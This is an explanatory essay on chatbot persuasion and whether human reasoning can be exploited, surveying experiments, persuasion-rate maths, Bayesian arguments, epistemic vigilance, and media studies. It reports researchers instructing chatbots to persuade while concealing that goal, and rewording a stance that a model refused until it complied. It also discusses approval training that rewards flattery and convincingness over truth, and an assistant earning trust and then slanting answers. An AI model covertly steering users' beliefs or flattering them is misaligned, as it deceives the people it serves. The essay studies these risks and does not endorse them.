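# How easily language models influence people, and whether human reasoning can be exploited

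## What influence means and how studies measure it

People get many of their views, habits and decisions from what they read, watch and talk about, and some of their conversations are now with chatbots. How easily does this influence change people? And is human reasoning "hackable", meaning that someone can pick a conclusion first, true or false, and then build arguments that lead people to it? The evidence on chatbots seems to conflict. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, paid British adults to discuss politics with a chatbot, and a conversation of about nine minutes moved their opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Yet Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found almost no change after eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly argued against its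 users' views. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for traces of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections and found hardly any. Some of this conflict is real, but some of it comes from comparing different quantities.

### What can change

A belief is a view about what is true, such as that a conspiracy took place. An attitude is a leaning for or against something, such as a tax. People can also state an intention, carry out an act, or repeat the act until it becomes a habit. One of these can change without the others. In *Persuasion*, a survey of the economic evidence, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) describe a door-to-door fundraising experiment in which 10.9% of the households that opened the door gave money to an out-of-state charity. People who answered a survey in the same study consistently ranked that charity last of five, so the donors probably gave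 for reasons other than strong support for the cause.

Chatbot research more often has the opposite gap, because it measures attitudes or intentions but not actions. David Rand, a senior author of two large sets of chatbot experiments, noted in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that a voting intention is not a vote. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured commitments as well as beliefs. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot or read information cards, and rated it again. The researchers then asked them for a commitment in principle, followed by one involving money.

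DellaVigna and Gentzkow exclude research that relies mainly on self-reported attitudes and look at purchases, votes and donations. So the best evidence on television and advertising is mostly about behavior, unlike the evidence on chatbots, which is mostly about attitudes. Habits are even harder to measure, since a researcher has to follow people for weeks or years to see one form.

### Persuasion and manipulation

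DellaVigna and Gentzkow use "persuasion" in a wide sense, to mean using messages to change what someone believes or does. Their definition excludes payment and coercion, but it includes an attractive picture on a leaflet as well as the information printed under it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word more narrowly, to mean giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or deceives a person's judgement.

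In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) define influence, persuasion, manipulation and deception as nested categories. Influence is anything that changes beliefs or behaviour. Persuasion is influence that works through a person's thinking and that they could in principle resist. It includes rational persuasion, which relies on open argument and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Deception is manipulation through false beliefs.

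Nobody has found a definition of manipulation that fits all the cases. One influential account defines it as hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as counterexamples, because they are hard to miss but people still call them manipulative. A stricter account requires that the influence bypass reason altogether, which excludes almost everything except the kind of subliminal advertising described in popular legend.

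It can also be hard to tell whether a true statement is manipulative. A surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate is not lying, but some evidence suggests that more patients then choose the operation. One defence of the surgeon is that any wording pushes the patient one way or the other. The encyclopedia entry counters this defence with the example of a man on a crowded train, who cannot avoid bumping into people but is not excused if he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. Jones and Bergen also give the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion.

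Many chatbot experiments are hard to classify as either persuasion or manipulation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) instructed a chatbot to argue with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it aimed to persuade. Its users received reasons they could inspect, which is persuasion in Simon's sense, but anyone who thinks a concealed purpose is enough for manipulation would call the same conversation manipulative. A large effect in such an experiment therefore shows that people changed their views, but not whether they reasoned well in doing so.

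The definition also has legal consequences. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish between process harm, the wrong done to someone by trying to subvert their judgement even if the attempt fails, and outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. The EU's AI Act is mainly concerned with outcomes, since it prohibits manipulative techniques where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. According to the law firm Wiggin, the accompanying EU guidelines distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion" partly by transparency, respect for autonomy and the user's consent.

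### How a chatbot comes to argue a case

A language model is an AI system trained on text to produce text. It learns from hundreds of billions of words or more to predict how people use language, including how they plead, advertise and debate. Developers then train it further to shape how it behaves, a stage called post-training. A chatbot is a language model set up for conversation.

Post-training can aim at persuasion directly, and Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained models further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, so that the models would imitate them. For reward modelling, they used 56,283 conversations to train a separate model that predicts how far a reply will shift the user's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the user saw only the one with the highest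 predicted effect. (Strictly speaking, reward modelling of this kind leaves the chatbot as it was and filters what it produces.)

Writing a prompt is much easier. A prompt is the text a model responds to, and whoever runs a chatbot can include instructions in it that users never see. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took their prompt word for word from Hackenburg and colleagues. It states a policy stance and tells the model to win the user's support for it, or to strengthen that support if the user already agrees, without mentioning this goal. It also tells the model to act as a canvasser who leads with evidence the user is unlikely to know, cites studies and experts, and corrects misconceptions.

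Such instructions do not always work. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tried out their 60 policy stances, the model refused to campaign for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals" in five of ten runs. After they softened the wording, it complied in all ten.

Researchers disagree about whether the word "intend" applies to language models. Jones and Bergen describe how to avoid this dispute by tracing persuasive output to its source: examples in the training text, rewards during post-training, or instructions in the prompt. In most of the experiments, the researchers wrote the instructions, so the purpose of persuading is clearly theirs.

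### Kinds of study

Most of what researchers know about persuasion by chatbots comes from survey experiments, in which participants, usually paid, are randomly assigned to see or discuss something and then answer questions. In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, each participant passed a short writing test, received one political issue at random, answered three questions about it on a 0–100 scale and explained the answers in writing. Those in the treatment group then had a conversation of two to ten turns with a chatbot instructed to argue for a set position. Everyone answered the three questions again, and the researchers compared the treatment group's answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, a difference between large groups is hard to explain by anything except the conversation. But participants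 had to complete at least two turns to be paid, and campaigns cannot count on that much attention from voters.

A field experiment also uses random assignment, but in ordinary life. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe one in which a candidate for governor of Texas randomly chose which media markets would get his television and radio advertisements early and which would get them late. In others, researchers randomly chose households for a canvasser to visit, then checked public records to see who had voted. Many people in such studies ignore the message.

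When researchers cannot assign something at random, they can sometimes use a natural experiment, in which events outside their control come close to random assignment. For example, Fox News entered the cable systems of some American towns but not others between 1996 and 2000. After researchers allowed for differences between the towns, which towns got the channel was largely idiosyncratic, so they could estimate its effect by comparing how the towns voted. But if the towns with Fox had already been drifting to the right, the estimate would include that drift.

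Observational studies give weaker evidence of influence when chance did not decide who was exposed. Companies advertise more when they expect to sell more, so advertising and sales can rise together even if the advertisements do nothing. Chat records have a similar flaw, because people choose what to bring to a chatbot and may already be changing their minds when they open it. A case report, which follows one person or a few in detail, can show that something happened and suggest how. It cannot show how often it happens, and it seldom settles what the person would have done without the chatbot.

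The choice of comparison group matters as much as the design. An active control is a group that does something similar but neutral, such as chatting with a bot about an unrelated subject. *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot that used data from wearable sensors, shows why such a group is useful. Participants felt calmer and more pleasant after their sessions, but people who used the comparison chatbot improved by about as much. Without a comparison group, the researchers might have attributed the improvement to the wearable data.

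In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, all participants talked to the persuasive chatbot and only the disclosures around it varied. This suited their question, which was about disclosure, but it means that the 12.6-point rise in support for the policies in their control group is a change from before to after, not a comparison with people who did not talk to the chatbot. Kalla used an unmodified chatbot as the active control. The control group of Akbulut and colleagues read cards that favoured one side, so their results show how much a chatbot adds to one-sided reading, which is presumably less than it would add without any reading.

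### The persuasion rate

Field studies reach very different shares of their audiences, which makes their raw results hard to compare. DellaVigna and Gentzkow therefore convert them, where they can, into a persuasion rate: the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who received a message and were not already persuaded. The formula is

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

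where f is the persuasion rate in percent, yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups that do the thing in question, eT and eC are the shares of the two groups that received the message, and y0 is the share that would have done it with no message at all.

Their example is a mailing that urges people to vote. Turnout is only 1 percentage point higher in the treatment group than in the control group, but only 10% of the treatment group received the mailing, and 80% of people would have voted anyway. The rate is therefore 100 × 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. In a treatment group of 1,000, the mailing reaches 100 people, 80 of whom would have voted anyway, and it persuades 10 of the other 20. If it had reached all 1,000 and still added only ten votes, it would have persuaded 10 of 200, and the rate would be 5%.

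The calculation assumes that the people the message reaches are no more inclined to vote than the rest. It also needs numbers that researchers often lack. If y0 is unknown, DellaVigna and Gentzkow use the control group's figure instead. If they don't know how many people received the message, they assume that everyone in the treatment group did and no one in the control group did, which gives a lower bound on the rate. The correction can make a large difference. Three partisan news outlets that shifted the vote by 0.4, 2.2 and 11.2 points all have rates of roughly 10 to 20%.

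A message can have a high persuasion rate and still have a negligible effect on an election if it reaches few people who are open to it. In survey experiments, including those on chatbots, nearly everyone in the treatment group receives the message, so the results show how persuasive it is when people pay attention. A campaign's effect also depends on how many people pay attention.

### Points, standard deviations and votes

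The persuasion rate works for actions that a person either takes or does not take. Attitude scales need other units, which have no fixed conversion rate between them.

| Study | Shift on a 0–100 scale | Shift in standard deviations | Changed answers to a two-way question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, policy support | 12.6 | about 0.49 | not given |
| *Just the Facts*, conspiracy belief | 11.62 | 0.57 | not given |
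| Vanguard, US voters | almost 4 | not given | about 1 in 25 |
| Vanguard, Canadian and Polish voters | up to 10 | not given | about 1 in 10 |
| Kalla, one open attempt to persuade | not given | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

A shift in people's answers can be validly reported in points or in standard deviations, which measure how spread out a group's answers are. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, answers had a standard deviation of about 26 points before the conversations, so a shift of 12.6 points is roughly half a standard deviation. The shift in *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on talking people out of conspiracy beliefs, was smaller in points but larger in standard deviations, because the answers were closer together.

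A shift in attitude changes a person's vote only if it carries them past a threshold. If everyone in a town moved up ten points, a person who started at 45 would cross the middle of the scale, but a person who started at 20 would not. Simon compares a ten-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. The number of people who switch depends on how many started near the threshold. If the views of Kalla's participants varied as much as those of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, 0.36 standard deviations would be about 9 points on the scale. That shift accompanied a change of 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about economic policy. In Canada and Poland, a shift of up to 10 points accompanied about one person in ten changing their voting intention. Fewer people are probably near the threshold when the question is which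 party to vote for.

The wording of results adds to the confusion. Hackenburg and colleagues call a point on their attitude scale a "percentage point", which makes a ten-point shift sound like one person in ten changing sides. They also report that conversation with one model was 41% more persuasive than a written message from it, an advantage of 2.94 points on that scale.

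## The theoretical case that human reasoning can be exploited

Human reasoning is hackable on a subject if someone can deliberately lead people to either of two opposite conclusions about it in the same way. Mistakes that nobody planned don't meet this definition. Persuasion alone doesn't either, since a mathematician who proves a theorem to a class convinces her students but could not have convinced them of the opposite result in the same way.

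The argument that human reasoning can be exploited starts from the premise that people judge a claim partly by how convincing the arguments for it sound. Arguments for false claims can sound convincing too, so a person or machine that tries enough arguments and keeps the convincing ones will eventually find some that lead people to false conclusions. Lawyers and advertisers have always searched this way, but slowly, whereas a language model can draft many versions of an argument in the time a person needs to write one.

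Hardly anyone disputes that arguers sometimes exploit human reasoning, but people disagree about how reliably an arguer can do this, on which subjects, and with how much effort.

### How far a convincing argument should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes the argument more exact. For a reader who has just met a convincing argument, it is

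odds after = odds before × P(convincing argument | claim true) / P(convincing argument | claim false)

where the fraction compares how often true and false claims come with convincing arguments. Suppose the reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, and convincing arguments are four times as likely for true claims as for false ones. A chance of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by four gives odds of 1 to 1, so belief should rise to 50%.

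Counting gives the same result. Of 100 such claims, 20 are true and 80 are false. If 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones have convincing arguments, that is 16 true claims and 16 false ones. A reader who believes one of these 32 claims has a 50% chance of being right.

Suppose instead that the arguments come from someone who can make any claim equally convincing. This person argues convincingly for 80% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones, which makes 16 true claims and 64 false ones. A convincingly argued claim then has a 16 in 80, or 20%, chance of being true, the same as before the argument, so the reader's belief should not change. A reader who still raises their belief to 50% has been exploited through a habit that worked well with other arguers.

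The error grows with each additional argument. If the reader treats each new argument as independent evidence of the same strength, a second one raises their belief in the claim from 50% to 80% and a third raises it to 94%, even though the claim is still 20% likely to be true.

In practice, readers seldom know which kind of arguer they face. If half of the arguers are of the first kind and half can make anything convincing, the fraction in the formula falls from 4 to 1.6, and a convincing argument should raise belief from 20% to only about 29%. This also hurts honest arguers, because their arguments should raise belief to 50%, but a sensible reader who can't tell the two kinds apart will stop at about 29%.

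The calculation treats convincingness as a single measurement, but real arguments have parts that a reader can check, for example by looking up a source or redoing a sum. Checking is a real defence against invented facts but a weak one against selective reporting, because an arguer who reports only the facts that favour one side can pass every check. Even Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who thinks people are hard to mislead, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a clever writer can quite easily make a misleading case look persuasive by choosing which evidence to report, though he disputes other parts of the argument.

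### Refusing to be convinced

If convincing arguments are worthless as evidence on some subject, the obvious defence is to ignore them. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay by the Slate Star Codex blogger Scott Alexander, describes how he came to do this with ancient history. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a famous work of pseudohistory, and it seemed so obviously right that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously right, and then the replies to them, which convinced him again that Velikovsky was right. He went back and forth like this several more times.

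Reading other cranks changed his mind. Each had a theory that seemed practically proven, but the theories contradicted one another. Noah's flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. At least some of the arguments had to be wrong, so he could not rely on his own sense of being convinced on this subject. He decided to accept what professional archaeologists believe and to ignore good arguments against it, even when he cannot answer them. He calls this epistemic learned helplessness, and justifies it with the Bayesian reasoning in the second case above, that a reader should stay with the prior where false arguments sound as good as true ones.

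This is one man's recollection, and he picked the example because it was so extreme. But it illustrates a check that needs no expertise. Alexander noticed that the same method of persuasion led to incompatible conclusions, even though he never found the flaw in Velikovsky by himself. Someone who hears only one well-made case, from one source, can't make that comparison.

Alexander thinks most people are right to use this defence most of the time and refuse to let anyone talk them into beliefs that sound weird. Otherwise, he writes, politicians, dishonest businessmen and smooth-talking partners could argue them into anything. He still trusts his own judgement in most cases, and uses the defence for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

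A reader who ignores every argument also misses the correct ones. In the example of 100 claims, this reader still gives each claim a 20% chance of being true, including the 20 that are true. Alexander accepts this drawback for most people, but he is glad that some never learn to ignore arguments. They are more likely to become Velikovskians, or even terrorists, but only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

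Medicine has a partial solution. Alexander heard someone complain that doctors ignore exciting new studies, and also that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. Doctors ignore new studies because so many are wrong, and wait for repeated trials and reviews by expert bodies. They eventually accept true findings this way, but the process relies on trustworthy reviewers. An arguer who can't convince people directly may still be able to influence whom they defer to.

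### Adversarial examples for people

A second line of argument comes from machine learning. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier give the wrong answer. For instance, someone can change a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, but an image-recognition program that labeled the original correctly mislabels the new version. The program works well on ordinary photographs but fails on this one because someone searched for a change that would cause an error.

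Some AI safety researchers suspect that human judgement has similar weak points. People formed their intuitions and values in a limited range of situations, and there is little reason to expect these to work far outside it. On the pessimistic version of this view, people judge sensibly within only a small range of possible inputs, and badly in most of the rest. A well-meaning AI system could then cause harm by accident. If it tried to work out what its users most want, or wrote a moral argument they asked for, it might in effect search for inputs that they judge badly, and produce an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

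One reply is that people have two ways of judging, quick intuition and slow explicit reasoning, and each can check the other. When an argument seems valid but its conclusion seems absurd, people feel confused, and the confusion is a warning. People have also used explicit reasoning successfully on subjects far removed from anything early humans dealt with, such as quantum physics. Image classifiers, by contrast, fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they learned from, which is a much more basic failure.

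The pessimists accept that the check exists, but doubt that it would hold against a strong optimiser. Intuition and reasoning can fail in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already wanted to believe. One of them can also be so confident that it overrides the other. Cults suggest that human persuaders already get past both in some people. And in machine learning, adversarial examples made for one neural network often fool others with a different design, so adding a second network as a check helps less than one might hope. (Whether intuition and explicit reasoning are more different from each other than two neural networks are is anyone's guess.)

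Some direct evidence comes from vision. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that image changes designed with machine-learning models also shift how people classify the images, though far less than they shift the machines' classifications. This difference counts against a close analogy between people and machines, but the evidence is weakened by the fact that the changes were optimised to fool machines. Changes optimised to fool people might affect them more.

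### A program trained to steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a program, the adversary, to steer people's behaviour in simple tasks that involved no arguments. Training it directly on human players would have been too slow, because it needed a huge number of attempts. So they first trained a neural network to predict a player's next move, using records of people playing each task without an adversary (for the first task, these came from an earlier study). They then used this network as a simulated player and trained the adversary on it by reinforcement learning. The adversary tried different ways of running the task and got a reward whenever the simulated player did what the researchers wanted. Finally, they let the adversary run the task for new human players, recruited online.

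In the first task, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face if the choice had earned a cent or a sad face if it hadn't. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It aimed to make players prefer one target square, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so neither was better overall. The 157 players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. The simulated player, which the researchers had trained on data from 484 people, chose it 76.4% of the time.

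The adversary did this mainly by timing the rewards. It rewarded the target square early on, until the player had settled on it, and then placed the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square and see them. With players who tended to alternate, it placed the other square's reward on the turn right after they had tried that square without success, when they were about to switch back.

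The second task measured self-control. Players saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common kind, which made up 90% of them, and hold back for the rare kind. Here the adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and could not see the player's responses. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, where people had made more mistakes in the earlier data, but did not bunch them all together, because players would then have stayed alert for that short stretch.

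The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round the human player received 20 units and could invest any part of them. The experimenters tripled the investment and passed it to the adversary, which chose how much to pay back. One version of the adversary aimed to earn as much as possible. It began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing, and paid back nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a version that aimed at a fair outcome. The fair version used some of the same trust-building, and it left a smaller gap between the two players' earnings than random repayments did. So the method can also steer people towards a good outcome.

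The first task resembles argument by selective reporting quite closely. Every reward the players saw was genuine and the adversary told them nothing false, but it controlled which part of the truth they saw. Preferring the target square was reasonable given what they had seen. Their mistake, if it was one, was to treat a selected sample as a fair one, as the reader who goes to 50% does in the Bayesian example.

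In other ways the tasks are much easier to exploit than a conversation. The adversary controlled everything relevant that the players could observe. The players could not look anything up, ask a friend or consider who was giving them the information, and only cents were at stake. The adversary also got an exact signal after every simulated move. In a conversation, someone making an argument faces an audience that already has opinions and can leave.

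The experiment also suggests that an adversary needs a good model of its target. Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm and then tested it on the simulated human player. The player chose the target square only 58.1% of the time, because the adversary's tactics suited a different kind of learner. How well an adversary could exploit people with arguments therefore depends a lot on whether anyone can get enough data about what convinces people.

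### Training on approval

Developers of language models already collect something close to such data. In post-training, they commonly ask people to compare or rate a model's replies, then train the model to produce more of what people rated highly. True and useful replies get higher ratings when raters can check them, for instance by running code, but otherwise raters have to go by how good a reply seems, and training rewards whatever seems good. A model trained this way could become better at convincing people than at being right, even if nobody intended it.

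Part of the problem is that persuasion is cheap to measure. A developer can find out whether a conversation changed someone's mind by asking them, but may need an expert to judge whether an explanation was correct. In moral philosophy, even experts disagree about what would count as correct. If participants earn $20 an hour, a ten-minute conversation costs a little over $3, so $100 million would pay for about 30 million conversations, more than 500 times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues used for their reward model.

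The signal is also flawed from the persuader's point of view, because it records what people say right after a conversation, which may not match how they act or what they believe a month later. A system trained on it might learn to win quick agreement, perhaps by flattery or by repeating what the user already thinks, without learning to change anyone's mind. Researchers can follow people for longer, but they then get fewer results and have to wait for them. Developers can also use experts and factual tests in training alongside approval, so the argument identifies one pressure on the model without showing how strong it is compared with the others.

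### Epistemic vigilance

The opposing case begins with an objection to the argument's first step. People judge a claim by who is making it and why, as well as by how convincing it sounds.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, proposed that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Listeners benefit from a message if it is true, but speakers benefit if it has the effect they want, whether or not it is true. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them, and listening would stop being worthwhile. Yet humans rely on what others tell them more than any other animal does. Sperber and colleagues conclude that people must be able to adjust their trust well enough for communication to benefit them on average, and that this ability evolved together with communication.

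Mercier, a co-author, developed the idea in his book *Not Born Yesterday*. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he gives examples to show that communication lasts only if receivers have reason to believe it. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach, and the dogs can trust this as a sign of fitness because a sick or injured gazelle could not do it. A foetus, by contrast, has no honest way to signal how much food it needs. It produces large amounts of hormones to get more from its mother, she produces hormones to resist, and the amount of food she provides stays about the same.

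Mercier thinks our ancestors started out distrustful and accepted more information from one another as they got better at checking it, rather than starting out gullible and learning to doubt as deceivers improved. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to help them find something, because they live among others whom they have little reason to trust. Humans accept vastly more information from one another. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017), a review of the psychological evidence, describes several ways people check a message. They compare it with what they already believe, consider whether its source is competent and well-meaning, and evaluate its arguments.

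Some psychologists hold almost the opposite view, that people believe first and doubt later. In a well-known experiment discussed by Sperber and colleagues, Daniel Gilbert and his co-workers told participants they would learn Hopi words. Participants read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE, and the researchers sometimes distracted them while that word was on the screen. Distracted participants later tended to remember false sentences as true, as if they had accepted each sentence on reading it and not gone on to reject it. In Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, Mercier quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's conclusion that the mind's fast, automatic part "is gullible and biased to believe".

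Sperber and colleagues reply that checking takes effort, so people save it for claims that matter to them, and nobody had any reason to care what a Monishna is. In a later experiment with a similar design, other researchers used sentences such as "Patrick is a good father", which are informative even when false, and the automatic acceptance disappeared. This is good evidence against the idea that people always believe a claim before they evaluate it. It is weaker evidence about how well people check claims once they are paying attention, because the experimenters told them which sentences were false.

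Vigilance changes what the Bayesian example predicts. A vigilant reader in effect estimates, for each source, how much more likely it is to argue convincingly for a true claim than for a false one. When a source seems misleading, the estimate falls towards 1 and its arguments stop changing the reader's mind. So if misleading content became common, Mercier would expect people to become more stubborn, which he thinks is already the larger problem. Most people who reject vaccines or believe in conspiracies have heard the correct account and turned it down. Alexander accepted that he would reject some correct arguments too, and on Mercier's account most people already do.

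He also doubts that a better arguer would find an audience. A complicated case takes a whole book to make, and he says that if an AI wrote the most persuasive book ever, "five people are going to read the book". The weak effects of most political campaigns are consistent with this view.

### How far the evolutionary argument reaches

The evolutionary argument applies best to short encounters with strangers. Our ancestors would have done badly if a stranger could quickly talk them into giving up food or changing sides, so it would be surprising if there were easy ways to do this to people now. The argument applies less well to someone a person depends on, such as a spouse or a cult leader, because people have always had to rely on others, and those they rely on have always been able to influence them.

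The argument also requires only that communication be beneficial on average, which leaves room for particular failures, even large ones, as long as they are rare or used to be. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* similarly agrees that people are far less gullible than their reputation suggests, but finds the claim that vigilance makes deception rare and mostly unsuccessful much less persuasive. The second claim does not follow from the first, because people can be generally good at detecting deception and still be deceived often.

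Human reasoning may also be exploitable because our environment has changed. Our vigilance evolved among people who knew one another. The interviewer for 80,000 Hours compared modern persuasion to snack food, which thousands of food scientists have designed to get past instincts that once led people to a healthy diet. Mercier agreed that such a mismatch exists but thought it modest. He said that even in a world full of cheap calories, most overweight people exceed what they need by only about 10%. That surplus is small on any single day, but it makes people overweight over time, and small errors of belief can add up too, like the three arguments that took the reader from 20% to 94%.

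Chatbots particularly challenge Mercier's point about attention. He accepts that people change their minds in long discussions with someone they have no reason to distrust and who can answer their objections. He also thinks AI could improve most on existing writing by personalising arguments. He suggests that the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade far more of his readers if he could talk to each of them. But in that interview, Mercier could not see how anyone could do this on a large scale, because people have so little time. A chatbot can talk to many people at once, and its users have already chosen to spend time with it, though they may not want to spend that time on politics.

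An assistant could also win the trust of users who are properly vigilant. Suppose it gives correct answers for months on recipes, train times and spreadsheets, where users soon find out if it is wrong. They would reasonably conclude that it is competent, and start to trust it on questions they can't check. If whoever runs it then slants only the answers to those questions, users would have no reason to suspect it from past experience, which covers only the answers they could check.

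### What would count against each side

The case for exploitation requires that the more a system is optimised to persuade, the less its persuasiveness depends on whether its claims are true. Researchers could test this by having the same system argue equally hard for true and false claims, to readers who don't know which is which. If the true claims stayed much more persuasive however hard the system tried, their truth would be contributing to the persuasion, which would weaken the case. If their lead shrank towards nothing, the fraction in Bayes' rule would be approaching 1, and readers who kept changing their beliefs in response to the arguments would be making the same error as in the example. Experiments with false arguments come closest to this test.

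The argument that vigilance protects people holds only if they notice when a source deserves less trust, or at least stop listening to it. A demanding test would be to warn people that a chatbot may lie to them and can produce fake pictures and sources, then let them talk to it for as long as they like. If half of them preferred it to their other sources of information afterwards, and still did days later, it would be hard to argue that their vigilance works.

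Forecasts made before chatbots became common did not treat that result as likely. In 2021 one AI safety researcher estimated a 15% chance that technology capable of it would be possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and called the number very made-up. The researcher gave 30% each to two slower routes: a companion that influences someone over months about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, and an assistant that people trust above their friends on questions they can't check. Another forecaster, writing in 2020, expected persuasion tools and the defences against them to improve together, and public reasoning to get gradually worse overall. He thought it improbable that truth would win more often if every side had equally good tools.

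Both sides can easily explain away results that contradict them. A believer in exploitation can blame a failed attempt at persuasion on weak optimisation, while a defender of vigilance can say that a successful attempt concerned a subject that didn't matter enough for people to bother checking. The second explanation is somewhat plausible for the survey experiments, since someone paid to discuss a policy with a chatbot loses nothing by moving ten points on a scale. It would be much less plausible if people changed how they spend their savings or whether they take their medicine. A fair test would have to set in advance how much is at stake for the participants and how strongly the system is optimised to persuade them.

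## How news, advertising and television change votes and habits

Researchers have measured how older media change votes, purchases and births, all of which have consequences for the people who decide on them. The results look inconsistent at first. Campaigns before an American general election change almost no votes, while Brazilian soap operas led women to have fewer children, even though nobody designed them as family planning.

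### Getting people to vote or buy

DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculated persuasion rates for many kinds of message, adjusting for how many people each message reached and how many would have done what the sender wanted anyway.

| Message | Behaviour | Without and with the message | Share reached | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door-to-door canvassing, New Haven, 1998 | Voting | 44.8%, 47.2% | 27.9% | 15.6% |
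| Door-to-door canvassing, six cities, 2001 | Voting | 28.6%, 31.0% | 29.3% | 11.8% |
| One to three mailed cards, New Haven, 1998 | Voting | 42.2%, 42.8% | unknown | at least 1.0% |
| Five extra clothing catalogues, frequent customers | Buying something | 66.8%, 69.1% | unknown | at least 7.0% |
| Five extra clothing catalogues, occasional customers | Buying something | 33.9%, 36.7% | unknown | at least 4.3% |
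| Arrival of Fox News, 1996 to 2000 | Voting Republican | 56.0%, 56.4% | 3.7% | 11.6% |

Rates for a single method can differ widely. Telephone calls urging people to vote had a rate of 20.5% in one experiment and 4.5% in another.

The canvassers in the table urged people to vote but did not tell them whom to vote for. Someone who already approves of voting can do as the canvassers ask without changing their opinion. DellaVigna and Gentzkow add that most of the high rates come from local and other minor elections, where people are less committed, and that getting extra people to vote in a presidential election is probably harder.

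The evidence for product advertising is more mixed. The brewer Anheuser-Busch varied its advertising across markets in the early 1960s and found that sales rose both where it advertised more and where it advertised less, so it cut advertising in most of its markets. Two later reviews of many such tests found no detectable effect for a large share of advertisements. But small effects are very hard to detect. In an experiment with more than a million and a half Yahoo users, the group eligible to see a retailer's advertisements bought 3% more from it than the control group did, but even a sample that large was too small for the researchers to rule out chance.

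Advertising seems to work best on people who don't yet know the product. For one new yoghurt, showing an extra commercial each week to households that had never bought it had the same effect as cutting the price by 10 cents. Among households that had tried it, the effect of the commercial was a fifth as large and could have been due to chance.

A message can also influence people without giving reasons. A South African lender mailed loan offers to more than 50,000 previous clients and randomly varied their content. Including a photograph of a woman raised the share who applied from 8.5% to 9.1%, about as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by two percentage points did.

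### The arrival of Fox News

The best-known natural experiment on political media uses the gradual spread of Fox News, a conservative cable channel that started in October 1996. Cable systems could carry only a limited number of channels, so Fox had to persuade each local company to add it, often in place of another channel. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband, which had bought one of the first companies to sign with Fox, offered the channel in 32.5% of the towns it served, compared with 7.5% for Adelphia, which signed late. Whether people could watch Fox therefore depended a good deal on which cable company served their town.

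DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared 9,256 towns. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had gained Fox than in similar towns that had not. To rule out an earlier drift to the right, DellaVigna and Kaplan checked the changes from 1988 to 1992 and from 1992 to 1996, before the channel existed, and found no such gap. (An earlier draft of their paper had found no effect of Fox at all, so the estimate depends to some extent on the data and the method.)

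Fox News gained Republicans an estimated 200,000 votes nationwide, a small number but probably enough to decide the very close election of 2000. Estimates of how persuasive the channel was depend on who counts as a viewer. About 17% of people said they had watched Fox in the past week, but only 3.5% recorded at least one full half-hour of it in a diary. Fox convinced an estimated 3 to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican under the wider definition, and 11 to 28% under the narrower one.

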